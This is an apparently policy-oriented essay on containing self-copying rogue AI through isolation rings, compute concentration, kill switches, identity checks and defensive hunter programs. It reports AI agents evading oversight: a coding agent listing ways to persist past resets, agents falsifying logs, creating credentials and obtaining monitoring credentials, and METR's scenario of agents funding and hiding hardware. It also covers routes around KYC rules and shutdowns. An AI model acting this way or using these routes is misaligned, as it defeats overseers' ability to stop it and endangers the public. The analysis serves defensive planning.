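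Files and instructions that a copy leaves elsewhere also belong in the ring. Takashita had a commercial coding agent list its own tools and found six ways its work could outlast a reset, including changes to a code repository, messages, scheduled tasks and new agents. Removing the tools classed as giving network access blocked none of them. This is one agent's description of itself in a single session, but the risk is plausible because a scheduled task on another server could start a new copy after defenders had isolated the first.

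### Jumps, mistakes and bystanders

Rings are weakest against copies that make long jumps. Hardly any of Code Red's random spread would have fallen inside a ring, and the same is true of copies that rent servers with fresh accounts. A ring strategy can still work if jumps are rare and defenders find the resulting copies. Travellers brought smallpox into Europe 47 times between 1950 and 1971. Thirteen of those importations caused no further cases, and the average importation led to 15. But with an R of 3, the ring fails if more than a third of spread lands outside it, even if treatment inside it works perfectly. A ring strategy is therefore best suited to copies that move through stolen credentials and company networks.

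Defenders may also draw the ring in the wrong place, as officials did in 2001 when they culled low-risk sheep farms. They can correct this during an outbreak by checking what share of new copies turn up inside existing rings. If only half do, f is at most about 50 per cent, and they need to look for a link they have missed. The true value is probably lower, because defenders search more carefully inside the rings than outside.

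Isolating a hospital's servers could seriously harm patients who need them overnight, even if the servers are reconnected the next day. Firms could lose a day's business, but money can compensate them. At a hospital, defenders could instead cancel shared keys and block outside connections while leaving the internal network running. They could also exempt some machines, as Britain did with some cattle and rare breeds a month into the neighbour cull. How many they can exempt depends on the rest of the ring. In the cluster example, exempting machines that account for a tenth of the spread inside the widest ring would raise R from 0.57 to 0.81. With the ring that leaves new rentals open, the same exemption would raise R from 0.84 to 1.06, and the population of copies would grow again.

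It is less clear who could order the owner of an apparently clean machine to disconnect it. A company can isolate its own machines, and cloud companies can act against accounts they host, within their contracts and the law. For everyone else, defenders may have to rely on consent, as the researchers in Guinea did. If only two thirds of owners agreed, even the widest ring in the example would leave R at about 1.4. That much consent would be enough for a replicator with an R of 2, but for one with an R of 3, governments would need to decide before an outbreak who may isolate a machine, for how long, and who pays for the damage.

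## Does the concentration of computing in a few companies help defenders?

Defenders who need every owner's consent would have an easier job if there were only a few owners, and a handful of companies own most of the scarce AI chips that capable models need. These companies can monitor how customers use the chips, check who the customers are and switch the machines off. Jeff Watkins, one of the experts who doubted that AI models would soon roam the internet, told Live Science that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not yet copy itself because it needs so much hardware.

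### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google alone holds about a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022.

The companies that develop the best-known models mostly rent their chips, so if a model escaped control inside its developer's systems, the cloud company could switch off the machines even if the developer couldn't. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s (Nvidia data-centre GPUs) and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Both companies own very little of this hardware.

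These figures probably overstate the largest owners' share of the places where a copy could run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its estimates for China and puts "a significant minority" of the total under "Other". It also covers only the leading AI chips, but smaller models can run on ordinary computers and even on TV boxes, though slowly.

### What a joint shutdown would do to R

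Suppose a group of owners controls a share c of all usable hosts and closes them to rogue copies. If copies try hosts at random, only the attempts that land elsewhere can still succeed:

R = R0 × (1 − c)

This is the earlier formula for protecting hosts in advance, so the group must again control more than half of all hosts if R0 is 2, and more than 80 per cent if R0 is 5. The table uses Epoch AI's ownership figures as a rough measure of c.

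| Owners who act | c | R if R0 is 2 | R if R0 is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five largest | 71% | 0.58 | 1.45 |
| The same five without Google | 46% | 1.08 | 2.70 |
| The five, plus owners of half the remainder | 85.5% | 0.29 | 0.73 |

With an R0 of 2, the rogue AI population would shrink if all five companies closed their hosts, but it would grow if a single large company stayed out. In the worked example, the population doubles every week if nobody responds. If four of the five companies closed their hosts, it would still grow, but would take almost three months to double. If all five did, it would halve about every 17 days. With an R0 of 5, the population would grow even if all five took part.

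The formula assumes that the companies recognise every copy. Much of the world's AI runs in their data centres, so they can't simply close them and would have to pick out the rogue copies from among their customers. To bring an R0 of 2 down to 1, the five companies would have to recognise and turn away about 70 per cent of the copies that tried to use their machines, which would be difficult. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that when Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, it missed 20 of them in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. Those attacks were designed to be hard to spot, but a cloud company usually knows less about a customer's agent than Anthropic knows about its own.

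The formula also assumes that a refusal takes a copy as much time as any other failed attempt, which isn't true of copies that rent. If a refusal takes a tenth as long as a full attempt, closing 71 per cent of hosts lowers R only from 2 to 1.6. If copies also pass on to their offspring which companies to avoid, R hardly falls until the remaining companies run out of capacity or raise their prices.

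If rogue copies rent their computing, concentration does more to limit how many there can be than to stop them from multiplying. A thousand copies that each needed two H100s would use 2,000, about 0.1 per cent of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and could go unnoticed among the customers of a few small providers. A million copies would need more than OpenAI's total capacity at that time, which would be very hard to rent without the large companies.

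### What owners and governments can switch off

According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down an AI system is technically fairly simple if it runs only in data centres, but much harder if it has spread to personal computers. The practical and legal obstacles are larger than the technical ones. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) rank the possible responses in the United States from the most precise to the most disruptive.

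| Step | Who can take it | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the system | The developer or the firm using it | It hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it and cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud company | It has credentials that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies already run on other people's machines |
| Shut down the data centre | The operator | The operator refuses, doesn't respond or has lost control |
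| Force networks to cut it off | Internet and data-centre companies | One missed connection is enough |
| Cut the electricity | Utilities, grid operators, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

Companies can take the first four steps voluntarily. If they refuse, the government would realistically have to go to court, which takes time. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly. Cutting it might not work anyway, since backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection.

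Their main example shows how a rogue agent can go unstopped when responsibility is split between companies. A mid-sized firm licenses a closed model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in a data centre where it leases capacity. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, creates new credentials for itself under the firm's verified account, and sends the firm false logs. The developer of the model can't stop the agent because the licence gives it no control over the adapted agent or its hardware, and the firm doesn't know that the agent needs to be stopped.

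Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to systems that can't quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. They think shutting the systems down is unlikely to work against a population that copies itself faster than officials can issue orders.

The new powers that governments have proposed mostly concern who may order a shutdown. A bipartisan US bill from July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In Britain, members of the House of Lords called for similar powers, as Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. The government rejected the idea in September, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere (Slashdot's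 *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes the BBC's account). Countries that stay out create the same problem as companies that stay out. This is a good reason not to rely on a national switch alone, but a weaker reason not to have one, since each country that closes its hosts lowers R a little for everyone.

Somebody would also have to get the owners of the computers to act together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that no authority can currently enforce a shutdown across many organisations once copies of a rogue AI have spread among them.

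### Checking the customers

Identity checks could stop copies from renting machines. US cloud companies already have commercial reasons to check who is paying, but the law requires little checking. The US Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* ("know your customer"), published in January 2024, would require cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The department does not appear to have issued a final version.

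A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. US export controls had long restricted shipments of advanced chips to China but did not stop data centres in other countries from renting the same chips to Chinese companies, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives a threshold that works out at roughly 750 H100s.

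A copy of the largest model in Air and colleagues' study needs two H100s, so hundreds of copies could fit below this threshold. The rule also depends on where the customer's parent company is based, which doesn't show whether the customer is a rogue AI. Still, data centres will have to learn more about their large customers to comply, and that knowledge could help in an outbreak.

Seferis and Fist argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud companies could probably detect customers who split up a large computing job to avoid regulation. Rogue copies would be harder to link to each other, because each copy is a small, complete job. The company would have to notice that the accounts running them shared a source of money, a set of instructions or a pattern of behaviour.

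Even perfect identity checks affect only copies that open new accounts. An agent can avoid them by breaking into a server or by using an account that its owner has already verified.

### METR's case for a large rogue population

METR's 2024 threat model describes how a rogue population might become large despite these obstacles. First, people lose control of a capable model because someone publishes or steals its weights or the model escapes. Agents running on the model then earn money and spend it on computing power to run more copies. They hide enough of their hardware to survive shutdown attempts and eventually become numerous enough to do large-scale damage.

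METR found no decisive barrier to a population of rogue AI agents that could do the work of thousands or even millions of people. It estimated that agents with 5 per cent of the market for email scams that impersonate a company's staff or suppliers would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They could get past basic identity checks by setting up shell companies, or avoid the checks by buying gaming GPUs in shops. METR estimated that gaming GPUs made up about 10 per cent of the computing power then available for running models.

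The number of copies can be roughly checked against current prices. Air and colleagues estimate that renting the two H100s for their largest model costs $5 to $8 an hour, and that the single GPU for a smaller one costs $1 to $2. At those prices, $200 million a year would run between about 2,900 and 4,600 copies of the larger model, or between 11,000 and 23,000 of the smaller one. One running model can serve several agents at once, so the number of agents could be higher. Thousands of human equivalents therefore looks plausible if the agents earn that much, but millions would take far more money or much more efficient models.

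METR consulted experts and concluded that authorities trying to shut down rogue agents would probably miss most of the hardware if the agents spread it over many hidden clusters and used known methods of staying anonymous well. This seems reasonable for small clusters, since Conficker survived on nearly a million machines whose owners had nothing to hide. It is less convincing for large clusters, which need a lot of electricity and cooling, as well as regular deliveries of equipment.

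Researchers at METR disagreed about whether a rogue population would reach a large scale. There are good reasons to doubt it. Rogue agents would have to operate on the margins of the economy while companies and police kept closing their accounts, and each new copy would leave more traces. They would also compete with human criminals, who can use the same models. Their crimes may be hard to stop, but the agents also have to turn the proceeds into computing power, and the companies that sell it can refuse them. On the other hand, agents need only a few willing sellers, and a population shut down in one place can try again in another if it has kept some money.

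METR's threat model is now out of date about what AI can do. A year after its publication, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) still listed three main gaps in AI's abilities: passing identity checks, setting up copies that last, and getting past realistic security. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes copying onto outside machines as out of reach, citing the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 tests. Air and colleagues have since shown otherwise, at least for weak targets, with a chain of copies across four countries. Their agents broke into the machines, so they had no identity check to pass.

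The economic half of METR's argument has much less experimental support. Nobody has shown a population of agents paying for its own growth and hiding its hardware from people looking for it.

### Ways around the large companies

Concentration gives defenders more control over training models than over running them. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Once somebody has released or stolen the weights, controlling the largest data centres can slow the development of a better model, but each copy of the existing one needs only a small cluster.

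Progress in open-weight models keeps increasing what those small clusters can do. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. If a closed model could run a successful rogue population today, and that gap holds, anyone could download a comparable model in about four months. It might be too large for most computers at first, but more efficient models that fit on cheaper hardware tend to follow.

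Peer-to-peer rental markets make it easier to find hardware that the large companies don't control. On a market such as Akash, people and small firms rent their spare computers to strangers, who can pay in cryptocurrency. A lender sees only one machine, and may not know or care who the customer is. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that acquiring cryptocurrency is almost the same as acquiring resources, because it is so easy to exchange for goods and services. These markets barely change c, but if copies can choose where to rent, the markets could take the place of the one company that stays out.

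Smuggled chips may leave no formal records, so Barnett expects governments would struggle to find them through financial or supply-chain data. Their owners would also be reluctant to report a rogue AI to the police. But people who paid smugglers' prices for GPUs presumably intend to use them, and would notice if the AI were using them.

The effect of rival states is hardest to predict. Barnett warns that some might refuse to have their hardware tracked, secretly stockpile it before restrictions begin, or keep inspectors out of military data centres. A rogue AI on a country's own chips threatens that country too, so even hostile governments have a reason to remove it, though less reason to hurry if the copies are mainly attacking somebody else. Defenders in one country may also be unable to verify another's claim that it has cleared its machines.

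These routes would need to carry much more computing power to make a decisive difference against copies that try hosts at random. With an R0 of 2, the five companies together can stop growth only while they hold at least half of all computing power. For their share to fall below that, the computing power that others own would have to grow almost two and a half times relative to theirs, but the five companies' share increased between early 2024 and the end of 2025. Against copies that choose their hosts, that share matters less than the absolute amount of computing power outside it, and Barnett reports that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly.

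The most direct remedy would be to build the control into the chips. Axios describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for chips that stop working without a valid operating licence. This would give defenders some control over chips regardless of who owned them, but only over chips made with the mechanism. The mechanism would also have to withstand sophisticated attempts to disable it, and the countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to use it. Production is a good place to add such controls because a few factories make nearly all high-end AI chips.

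### Agents that depend on a company's model

The company that runs a closed model can refuse service to every agent that depends on that model, so c is close to one for those agents, no matter who owns the computers they run on.

An AI company trying to cut off rogue agents may need help, because the large cloud companies also sell access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic and would have to refuse the same agents. Agents with stolen access keys also look like ordinary customers until somebody links them to each other. Blocking agents is easier inside a single organisation. Axios describes a Salesforce product, Agent Kill Switch, that blocks the credentials an agent needs. It can do this for one request, one agent or the organisation's whole account.

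If an agent can switch to an open-weight model, it may keep running after a company refuses to serve it, though perhaps less competently. It doesn't need its own GPU, because many companies host open-weight models and answer requests for a fee. Each company can refuse the agent only on its own service. A copy that has its own weights and hardware doesn't need any of these companies.

A cut-off could therefore remove most of a population without ending it. Suppose there are 1,000 rogue agents, of which 950 depend on one company's model and 50 carry their own weights. If the company cuts off the 950, the other 50 remain. If those double every week, there will be 1,000 again after about a month, and a second cut-off would stop none of them. The delay is still useful, particularly if defenders use it to look for the remaining 50.

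### When the large companies are the weak point

Concentration also means that a single successful break-in could have enormous consequences. An intruder that took over as much hardware as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could run about 870,000 copies of a model that needs two H100s per copy. The intruder would skip the slow early stage in which most lines of copies die out by chance. In the network models described earlier, a large data centre is a hub, and hubs are the best place for defenders to intervene only while defenders control them.

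The largest companies spend heavily on security, but OpenAI still lost control of its own agents in July 2026. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could make several steps of their ladder fail at once. It might deceive or threaten the people who could order a shutdown, take over the computers that would carry out the order, or falsify the monitoring so that nobody saw a need for a shutdown.

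Smaller GPU rental companies, sometimes called neoclouds, may be more attractive targets. According to the software company MindStudio, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, has warned that neoclouds have limited cybersecurity and that the next rogue agents will try to take one over to run more copies of themselves. The reasoning behind this prediction is sound, because a neocloud can have enough GPUs for thousands of copies, and they would look much like its customers' normal work. Securing neoclouds would probably reduce the risk more than further securing the five largest owners, which already have more people watching.

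Whoever can cut off a rogue AI's computing can also cut off anyone else's. A company could do this to a competitor, and a government could do it to its critics or another country. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers who want kill switches have left it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Mistakes would also be harmful, since a shutdown could disrupt work around the world, as McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*.

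Some measures that help defenders would increase these dangers. Barnett recommends limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and offering them remote access instead, which would keep the hardware in a few large data centres that governments can track. It would also leave more people dependent on companies, often foreign ones, that could cut them off. A licensing system for chips would go further, and anyone who took control of it, including a rogue AI, could switch off the defenders' own computers.

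Much of the benefit doesn't require such broad powers. Cloud companies can usually suspend an account for breaking their terms, and a shared system for reporting rogue copies would let all of them act on one company's discovery within minutes. A court could review each suspension afterwards and order compensation for mistakes. Governments could keep the power to shut down a whole model or data centre for cases where the companies have refused to act or have lost control of their machines, and each order could have a time limit.

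## Could defensive programs hunt the copies down?

Cloud companies can switch off their own machines, but copies on other people's computers keep running until somebody removes them. Many owners took years to remove the Conficker worm. Instead of waiting for owners, defenders could use programs that find and remove the copies. These programs differ mainly in how much they can do without a person's approval.

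| Design | What the program decides for itself | Where it can act |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed scanner | Nothing, because it runs checks written in advance | Wherever its operator points it |
| Central clean-up command | Nothing, because infected machines obey an order to delete the malware | Machines that still listen for orders |
| AI agent within permitted networks | How to find copies, remove them and repair the machine | Networks whose owners have agreed |
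| Counter-replicator | Where to spread next and, if it uses AI, how to get in | Anywhere it can break in |

### What earlier hunters removed and broke

In 1971 an experimental program called Creeper moved between computers on the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. A later version copied itself, and another program, Reaper, deleted Creeper. There are no well-known reports that Reaper broke anything or that Creeper came back, but this was an easy case because Creeper was harmless and ran on only one kind of computer.

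Welchia, also called Nachi, did much more damage. In August 2003 the Blaster worm was spreading through a flaw in Windows when someone released Welchia, which got in through the same flaw, deleted Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch. It also flooded networks with messages as it searched for more machines. Nextgov's *Virus worms into NMCI* (2003) reports that many users of the US Navy and Marine Corps network lost email and internet access, although the network didn't fully crash. In a mailing-list post that week, the computer scientist Nicholas Weaver (2003) cited a report that three quarters of the network was unusable, and called the incident the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. The trade blog Smarter MSP says Blaster hadn't infected the Navy. At the State Department, Welchia slowed normal communications "to a crawl", according to InternetNews' *Welchia Hits State Department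 Computers*.

The same blog says Welchia was set to delete itself on 1 January 2004. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Nachia B Worm, Microsoft XML* describes a new version that appeared early that year. This version could break in through two more flaws and also removed files left by MyDoom, a newer worm. The expiry date limited the original program but couldn't stop anyone from releasing a modified one.

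Hajime, a worm discovered in October 2016, competed with Mirai for cameras, routers and other devices with factory-set passwords. It blocked four network ports that such worms use to get in, and displayed a message from its author: "Just a white hat, securing some systems." According to Symantec's *Hajime worm battles Mirai for control of the Internet of Things* (2017), these changes existed only in working memory, so a restart removed both the worm and its protection against Mirai. Herwig, Harvey and colleagues, in *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*, counted up to about 95,000 infected devices at a time and found no attacks by Hajime. The median infection lasted only about five hours, a sign that devices were often restarting and catching Hajime again.

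BrickerBot made the same kinds of device unusable. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nasty new bot bricks devices in ‘permanent denial-of-service’ attack* (2017), it didn't use its victims to spread, so it was closer to a fixed scanner than to a counter-replicator. The US government warned of the permanent damage in ICS-CERT's *BrickerBot Permanent Denial-of-Service Attack (Update A)* (2017). BrickerBot's anonymous author claimed to have destroyed ten million devices in about a year. The security company F5 notes that this would be a tiny share of the 8.4 billion connected devices forecast for 2017, and that owners may have bought equally insecure replacements.

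The claims made by BrickerBot's author are hard to check. Loeb (2017) reports that the author took credit for more than 60,000 internet outages in India in July 2017. The state-owned operator BSNL said nearly 2,000 modems were affected, according to domain-b's *BSNL asks internet users to change password after malware attack* (2017). Bose, in *Was It "BrickerBot"?*, gives a figure of 60,000 modems but questions whether BrickerBot was responsible. Modems were still vulnerable after people reset them.

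### Clean-up by court order

Police and courts have removed malware with much less disruption. One version of PlugX, a spying program, spreads on USB drives. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia paid $7 for the internet address that sent this version its orders, according to The Hacker News (2024). Infected machines at nearly 100,000 other addresses were contacting it every day. PlugX has a built-in command to delete itself, so Sekoia could have removed it from those machines. The company left that decision to national authorities because of the legal complications.

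The FBI tested the command and found that it didn't interfere with the computers' normal functions. The agency deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States under nine warrants, the last of which expired on 3 January 2025. It also arranged for internet providers to notify the owners, according to the Justice Department.

French authorities began their own clean-up in July 2024, a month before the FBI's first warrant, and offered the method to other countries, but few took it up. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for data on their infections, 22 showed interest in removing them and ten did so. Sekoia's system sent the command to 5,539 addresses, compared with the nearly 100,000 that had been connecting daily. Sekoia explained that the participating countries weren't the most heavily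 infected, and that some had chosen to clean only certain networks.

The command also couldn't reach offline computers or infected USB drives that weren't plugged in, as SecurityWeek points out, so PlugX could return from either. Sekoia had a second method that could also clean connected drives, but it required running new code on strangers' machines, and the campaign mostly used the simpler command.

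Central commands are therefore the safest of these methods, but they work only if the malware responds to them. A rogue AI that runs its own weights is unlikely to have a delete command that outsiders can use, so defenders would have to get into each machine, with or without the owner's permission.

### Why a hunter can run out of prey

A defensive program that needs rogue copies in order to spread tends to leave some of them running. *Encounter-based worms* (2007) models a defensive worm as a predator and a malicious worm as its prey. The predator can remove the prey from infected machines or protect machines that the prey hasn't reached. Which of these it does largely determines whether it can eliminate the prey.

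Suppose there are a million hosts, and a counter-replicator installs itself only on machines where it finds and removes a copy. Each hunter checks 100 machines a day at random and lasts ten days, so it checks 1,000 machines in its lifetime. If one host in 1,000 runs a copy, a hunter finds one copy on average and leaves one successor. If copies are any rarer, the number of hunters falls. The number of copies at which hunters just replace themselves is:

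number of hosts ÷ machines that a hunter checks in its lifetime

In the example, the balance is 1,000 copies. If the copies would otherwise grow at a rate of 0.1 per copy per day, as in the earlier worked example, 1,000 hunters are enough to hold them at that level, because together they check a tenth of all hosts every day. Faster-growing copies would support more hunters, but the balance would still be 1,000 copies.

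The two populations would rise and fall around these numbers, with about two months between peaks if the swings were small. During a deep trough the last copies might die out by chance. The hunters would then die out too, and a copy that started later from a stored file would meet no hunters.

In the model, extra cleaning can also increase the number of copies if it removes hunters as readily as copies. If owners clean an extra 5 per cent of infected machines a day in this way, the balance shifts to 1,500 copies and 500 hunters. Antivirus software that treated the hunter as just another worm could have this effect.

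In the late 1880s, California imported an Australian ladybird, the vedalia beetle, to control the cottony cushion scale, an insect that was destroying citrus groves. The beetle made the scale rare within a couple of years but didn't exterminate it. When growers began spraying DDT in the 1940s, they killed the beetles and the scale came back. Suppression was enough for citrus growers, who can live with a few scale insects, but it might not be enough against dangerous AI copies.

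### Hunters that don't need prey

Defenders can avoid this limit by running a fixed number of programs themselves. If 2,000 scanners on the defenders' own computers each checked 100 machines a day, they would cover a fifth of all hosts daily, however few copies remained. In the example, the number of copies would then shrink at a rate of 0.1 per day instead of growing at that rate, and 1,000 copies would fall to about one in 69 days. This assumes that the scanners can recognise a copy and access every machine.

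The sterile insect technique also uses a supply that doesn't depend on how many pests are in the wild. Factories breed huge numbers of the insect, sterilise them with radiation and release them to mate with wild ones, which have no offspring as a result. Suppose a wild population would grow fivefold each generation, and there are nine sterile males for every fertile one. Only one mating in ten produces young, so the population halves. If the factory releases the same number again, there are 18 sterile males for every fertile one, and the population falls by almost three quarters. The method becomes more effective as the pest becomes rarer, which is the opposite of what happens with the beetle.

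Releasing sterile insects eliminated the screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat living flesh, from the United States and later from Central America as far south as Panama. Since 2023 the fly has spread north again through Central America and into Mexico, so even this method needed continued effort. Sterile insects can't establish a population of their own. Defensive programs that can't copy themselves share this advantage, which is a good reason to prefer them.

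A counter-replicator can also keep spreading when copies are scarce if it installs itself on any open host. Suppose it has an R0 of 4 and, like Hajime, blocks copies only while it is running. It spreads until only a quarter of hosts are still open. Copies with an R0 of 2 need half the hosts to be open, so they die out even if the counter-replicator never removes one. But the counter-replicator must then stay on three quarters of all hosts indefinitely, because new copies could spread again if it left.

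A hunter that permanently patches a machine doesn't need to stay on it, but it must install the patch in time. *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* shows that the time a worm needs to spread widely grows only with the logarithm of the number of hosts. A worm would take about twice as long to spread through a million hosts as through a thousand, but a server that delivered patches at a fixed rate would take a thousand times as long to patch them, so a patch spreads much faster if machines pass it on to one another. Owners could agree in advance to accept and pass on patches signed by someone they trust, so the patch could spread without breaking into machines.

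A defensive patch also reaches most hosts sooner if it starts on many machines. Suppose there are 1,000 copies of the AI, and their number is growing at a rate of 0.1 a day, when defenders release a patch that spreads at 0.3 a day among a million hosts. If the patch starts from one machine, it takes 46 days to reach half the hosts, and by then there could be as many as 100,000 copies. If it starts from 10,000 machines whose owners have volunteered, it takes 15 days, and there would be at most about 4,600 copies.

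*Ethics in rotten apples* (2023) models a "white worm" that lies dormant on a device before it spreads and patches. The delay could give owners time to update the device themselves, but the malicious worm can still infect it in the meantime. Over a three-day delay, copies that double every seven days would increase by about a third, while copies that double every three hours could double 24 times.

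### AI agents that repair machines

AI agents can already find and repair software flaws without breaking into anyone's computer. In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a contest for systems that do this automatically. The systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43 of them, and they also found 18 real flaws. That October, Google DeepMind reported that its CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. Models have improved greatly since then, so these results probably understate what agents can do now.

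Writing patches faster helps only if people install them. Slammer spread through a flaw that Microsoft had patched months earlier. Publishing a patch can also help an attacker for a while, since Guan and colleagues' worm could use public descriptions of new flaws to exploit them. Agents that test and install patches across a company's network could therefore do more to stop an outbreak than agents that only write them.

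Suppose the owners of 60 per cent of hosts let such agents in, and the repairs stop 90 per cent of the copying attempts that would have succeeded there. If copies try hosts at random, an R0 of 2 falls to 0.92, and the number of copies shrinks even though the agents stay on networks where the owners allow them. An R0 of 3 would fall only to about 1.4, so defenders would also need to remove copies faster or persuade more owners to take part.

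The main risk is that a patching agent with administrator rights on every machine can break them all or give an intruder control of them. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Credentials for a patching agent would be even more useful to them. A company can limit the damage by giving the agent separate credentials for each part of the network and testing each patch on a few machines first.

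### RAND's comparison of last resorts

Running defensive programs only on permitted networks might not be enough if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice in that situation. It considers two kinds of defensive AI, an internet shutdown, and an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons.

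| Option | What would have to be true | Vermeer's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, to damage electronics below | The pulse disables enough hardware, the US has enough weapons, the AI suffers more than people do, and other nuclear powers don't retaliate | May not be viable |
| Stopping internet routing | The US gains control of nearly all backbone companies, and the AI can't find other routes | Very difficult, and would contain the AI without removing it |
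| Shutting down the domain name system | The AI needs domain names, and locally stored records are not enough | More practical, but a capable AI could probably work around it |
| Disconnecting exchange points and undersea cables | Countries agree, and thousands of people act at hundreds of sites | Infeasible at present, and would probably only slow traffic |
| "Digital vermin" that use up computing resources | They adapt fast enough to compete with the AI | Speculative |
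| "Hunter/killer AI" that removes the rogue AI | It is strong enough to win and stays under human control | Speculative, and the two conditions may conflict |

A nuclear electromagnetic pulse is the most destructive option and one of the least certain to work. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may be similarly well shielded. The power grid is more exposed, so the attack could leave people without electricity while copies survived in shielded buildings or backups. It would also look like the start of a nuclear war to other nuclear powers.

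The easiest part of the internet to shut down is probably the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them are headquartered in the United States. If the root servers were shut down, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, but an AI could avoid lookups by storing the numerical addresses. Physically shutting down the whole internet would mean disconnecting more than 1,000 exchange points, over 600 active or planned undersea cables, and many private connections. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but hospitals, banks and the people trying to remove the AI would lose their connections too.

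Digital vermin would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and fill them with useless calculations. If R0 were 2, they would have to make more than half of all hosts unusable to the rogue AI, and those hosts would be of little use to their owners either. Vermeer suggests an off switch for after the crisis but notes that the rogue AI might find it and use it first.

Hunter/killer AI would be more selective. Vermeer's best argument for it is that it could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to scrounge for computing power. But the hunter would have this advantage only if it ran in the defenders' own data centres and reached out to other machines from there. A hunter that copied itself onto captured devices would be as short of computing power as the rogue AI.

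Vermeer finds the AI tools highly speculative but more likely to work than the other options, and suggests using several measures together. The order would matter, because a hunter program that travels over the internet has to finish before anyone shuts the internet down. Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools may not be effective, which makes preventing a crisis especially important, and that governments should plan and coordinate before one happens. The conclusion about existing tools applies only to a catastrophe that has already spread worldwide. The paper deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, which would be more useful in a smaller outbreak.

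### Keeping a hunter under control

Breaking into a stranger's computer is illegal in most countries, even to repair it. A warrant can authorise the break-in, but the warrants to remove PlugX covered only computers in the United States. A counter-replicator that spread worldwide would need permission from nearly every country, and only ten countries used Sekoia's system, even though the command was simple and already available.

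Somebody else could also take over the hunter. Symantec warned that Hajime's author could open a command line on any infected device and turn the whole network into a botnet. Anyone who stole the author's signing key could probably have done much the same. Similarly, Aimé and Meslay (2024) write in *Unplugging PlugX* that anyone who owned the address Sekoia bought, or could intercept its traffic, could send commands of their choice to the infected machines. A self-copying AI hunter that escaped its operators' control would itself be a rogue AI, with hacking skills they had given it.

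Hunters can also set off an arms race. After researchers published Hajime's bugs and ways to detect it, its author fixed the bugs and changed the code to defeat the detection methods. When the FBI disrupted a different botnet of more than 200,000 devices, the hackers tried to stop the operation but failed, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China*. A hunter that detects only some copies will leave the others to multiply.

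Several safeguards have worked in practice. The PlugX operation had an end date, a command tested in advance and a system that let each country choose which networks to clean. Welchia's expiry date was a weaker safeguard because anyone who modified the program could remove it. It also relied on each machine's clock, which may be wrong, a problem Herwig and colleagues had to allow for when they tracked Hajime. A hunter that stopped unless it regularly received fresh permission would be safer, although a rogue AI could try to block the permission.

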